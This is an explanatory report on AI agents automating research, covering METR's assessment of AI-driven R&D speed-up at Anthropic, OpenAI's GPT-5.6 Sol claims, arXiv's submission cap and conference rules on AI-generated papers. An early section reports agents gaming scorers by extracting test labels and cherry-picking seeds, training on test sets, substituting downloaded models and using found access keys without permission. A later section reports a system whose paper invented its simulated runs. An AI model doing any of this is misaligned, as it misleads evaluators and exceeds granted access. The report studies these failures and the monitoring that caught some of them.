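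Training probably widens the gap between how well agents do on scored tasks and how well they do on open questions. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that developers have trained agents heavily on well-specified problems. A program that scores attempts can also supply the reward for training, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many automatically scored tasks for post-training.

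### Better scores without better methods

An agent can raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the measure. In the weak-to-strong project, agents extracted the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure about from the scoring program. They changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score went up or down. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next.

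None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Agents in *PostTrainBench* also broke explicit rules. Some trained on the test set or downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and some used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A language model checked runs for banned training data and substituted models, and flagged runs received the base model's score.

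A method can also follow every rule and still work only on the task the agent used to develop it. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas, developed on chat preferences, on new datasets. Both worked for mathematics, but only one worked for coding. They then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects that the trial did not draw out the model's own judgments well enough, so the result is not firm evidence against the idea. But the 0.97 is not a reliable estimate of the gain on other tasks or models.

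ScientistTwo's reviews show a milder form of the same problem. On the ICML problems, a first round of revision raised the acceptance rate from 47% to 80% with ScholarPeer and from 49% to 73% with the Stanford reviewer. A second round raised ScholarPeer's rate to 94%, but the Stanford reviewer's fell to 69%. The drop is small, but the second round seems to have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer without improving them.

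### How much research has this form

Karpathy said that a group of agents can work on improving any measure that takes reasonably little time and computing power to evaluate. Many useful engineering tasks meet this condition, such as making training faster or a classifier more accurate. Unless results from small models carry over to large ones, fewer tasks at the largest scale qualify, because a single test may take weeks on thousands of processors.

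Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot arrive at a good set of hypotheses, or learn what evidence would settle a question, by optimising a score. Falck and colleagues add that discoveries made by optimising for a benchmark tend not to generalise. The weak-to-strong results partly support this, though Karpathy's 20 changes did carry over to a larger model.

Researchers can create a measure for some tasks that lack one. Replicating a paper has no natural score, so Falck and colleagues had a language model write a grading rubric for each of 310 figures that agents had to reproduce. They used the resulting grades to train a small model that directs a coding agent. In fields outside its training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, according to the rubric-based judge. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to shift from having and testing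 ideas to designing measures that agents can optimize without overfitting.

The gain from automating scored work depends on its share of a project. If that share is $f$ and agents do it $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

With $k=10$, a project that is 50% scored work goes 1.8 times as fast, and one that is 90% scored work goes 5.3 times as fast. The first project can't go more than twice as fast, however fast the agents become, unless the unscored half also speeds up.

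## Evidence from use in AI companies and scientific publishing

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, so if research speeds up, their models should eventually improve faster. The pace of improvement is mostly evidence about teams of people with AI help, and a team can work much faster without any agent completing a study by itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took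 no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

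| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

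The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would also fit a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably contributed to the one in late 2025. But Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up people's research, but not that agents at Anthropic complete important studies by themselves.

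### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers' own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose these add growth rates of $g_c$ and $g_s$. If total growth doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, the growth from better methods has to rise by a factor of

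$$\frac{2(g_c+g_s)-g_c}{g_s}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to compute contributing 50% to 100% as much as better methods. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

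The answer is very sensitive to Cotra's assumption of equal importance. Under that assumption, labour must be about 6 times as productive for progress on methods to go 2.5 times as fast. It would need to be only 3.7 times as productive if labour had a weight of 0.7, but 21 times if it had a weight of 0.3.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate but only weakly supports it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

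A tenfold speed-up would also mean that at most a tenth of the researchers' original work still takes as long as it did before. This is hard to reconcile with the agents' poor judgment in the shadow evaluations, unless researchers spend little of their time on such judgment or Anthropic's internal models are much better at it.

### The redactions and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can check the benchmark scores of released models, but they must rely on METR's account of much of the rest, including its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

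METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

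In an earlier case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the document redacted a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

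According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects such progress and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who has read METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

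False statements in a securities filing can have legal consequences, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful. But outsiders can check an expectation about unreleased models only by waiting to see whether it proves correct. The threshold also concerns the pace of progress, so a company could meet it without an end-to-end system.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's July 2026 account comes closer to describing an autonomous project. According to IT之家's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol can post-train a smaller model, Luna, by itself. Sol also scored 16.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's index of tasks related to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

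DoNews' *GPT-5.6 Sol实现自主后训练，RSI指标超前代16.2%* (2026) lists the steps as setting the configuration, selecting processors, launching the scripts and verifying the work. These are substantial engineering tasks, but they do not include choosing a research question or working out why a method succeeds. The brief also reports that researchers who used Sol doubled their daily output of tokens (pieces of text) and ran more experiments, which does not necessarily mean they made more discoveries. The brief carries a notice that it is machine-written, so its details need confirmation.

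Later that month, OpenAI said that Sol had also improved the low-level programs that run its models and cut serving costs by 20%, according to *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (程, 2026). Agents already do well at this kind of work, which has a clear score. Outsiders would need the index's tasks, the logs of the Luna run and the cost data to check any of these claims. Using Luna would not help much, because a finished model's answers do not show who planned its training.

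### arXiv's limit

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

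arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Submissions to its category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years. As 闻 (2026) reports in Chinese-language coverage of the announcement, arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami papers", which divide one study into several.

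The limit affects only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers in a month. Rejected papers count towards it, because they take up moderators' time too. Large groups can avoid it fairly easily. telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

arXiv had tightened its rules before. In 2025 it began to require peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder reported that the change did not affect ordinary research papers, which are what end-to-end systems produce.

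### Why the rise does not count generated papers

September submissions to arXiv grew by about 9.6% a year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more than that.

End-to-end systems could have written all of those extra papers. Researchers who use AI to code and write, but still choose every question themselves, could also have produced them if each finished 63% more papers. The count would also rise if researchers split studies into smaller papers or if more people entered the field. All of these can happen at once, and the monthly total is the same whichever contributes most.

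Boboris reports that submissions per author have risen sharply at open-access servers generally. New researchers alone would not cause that, but the rise is equally compatible with AI assistance, splitting one study into several papers, and full generation by AI. Estimating how many papers are fully AI-generated would require reliable disclosure or an audit of a random sample.

### Ways to handle generated papers

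Requiring disclosure is the easiest response. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, forbids them to list it as an author, and holds them responsible for a paper's contents. But authors who expect disclosure to hurt a paper's chances have a reason not to disclose. A yes-or-no declaration also would not distinguish a paper with AI-polished prose from one that nobody had checked.

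A watermark could identify some generated text without the author's cooperation. In one common design, software secretly favours half of the vocabulary each time the model picks a word. If $k$ of a paper's $T$ words come from the favoured half, the test computes

$$z=\frac{k-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

With 600 favoured words out of 1,000, $z$ is about 6.3. A threshold of $z=4$ would wrongly flag about one in 30,000 unmarked papers, if the words in them were independent. But if another model rewrote the paper and brought the count down to 520, $z$ would fall to 1.3. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the source of the wording, not of the idea or the experiments.

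Withdrawing a paper, as Sakana AI's team agreed to do before its workshop trial, keeps faulty work out of the scientific record. But it depends on the developer volunteering, and other researchers lose a result if the paper was sound.

Requiring logs and code would address reliability more directly. Luo and colleagues recommended this after finding that logs and code made faults easier to detect. A conference could require them for every paper, so nobody would have to guess how much of the work AI had done. Reviewers, who usually do not inspect code now, would have more work, and some projects use private data that authors cannot release. Logs alone are not proof, because a system that invents results may also produce a plausible log, as happened with the simulated runs in Kimi Code's paper on visual prompts.

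Separate venues, such as Agents4Science, let generated papers compete openly without taking up reviewers' time at other venues. They suit developers who want to test a system. Authors who want the prestige of a leading conference have little reason to use them, and few people might read a good paper published there.

### Conference rules and the case for a ban

The leading machine learning conferences have mostly regulated how authors use AI. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models, held them responsible for the result, and could reject a paper without review for breaking these rules. NeurIPS was more permissive in 2025. It also held authors responsible for the whole paper, but it let them use any tool. They had to describe their use of a language model only if it was an important or unusual part of their method, not if it had just helped with the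 writing.

A disclosure requirement does not by itself exclude a fully generated paper that a person has checked and signed. Yanan Sui described a rule against purely AI-written papers at ICLR's main conference. This rule is hard to apply because someone who chose the topic and corrected two sentences could argue that the paper is not purely AI-written.

The best argument for a ban is that agents can write papers for little money, but reviewing them takes people a lot of work. Generating 10,000 papers would cost $90,000 at ResearchArena's $9 each. Reviewing them at ICLR's rate of 3.9 reviews per submission would take about 39,000 reviews, half as many as people wrote for the whole 2026 meeting. Nearly all of that work would be wasted if the papers were no better than ResearchArena's. A ban also ensures that some person understands each paper well enough to answer reviewers' questions.

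One argument against a ban is that a correct and useful result is worth having no matter who or what produced it. A ban is also hard to enforce without reliable detection, so it would mainly exclude authors who disclose their use of AI. Unless organisers made exceptions, it would also rule out blind trials of generated papers, which are one of the few ways to find out how good the papers are.

Avasthi (2026) objects even to arXiv's milder limit. She argues that it ties the pace of published science to the time volunteer moderators have, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. She considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. That defence does not cover end-to-end systems that choose their own questions. But a limit on submissions can be applied without distinguishing those systems' papers from human-directed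 work, so it slows a careful researcher with three good papers as much as someone who submits three generated papers without reading them.
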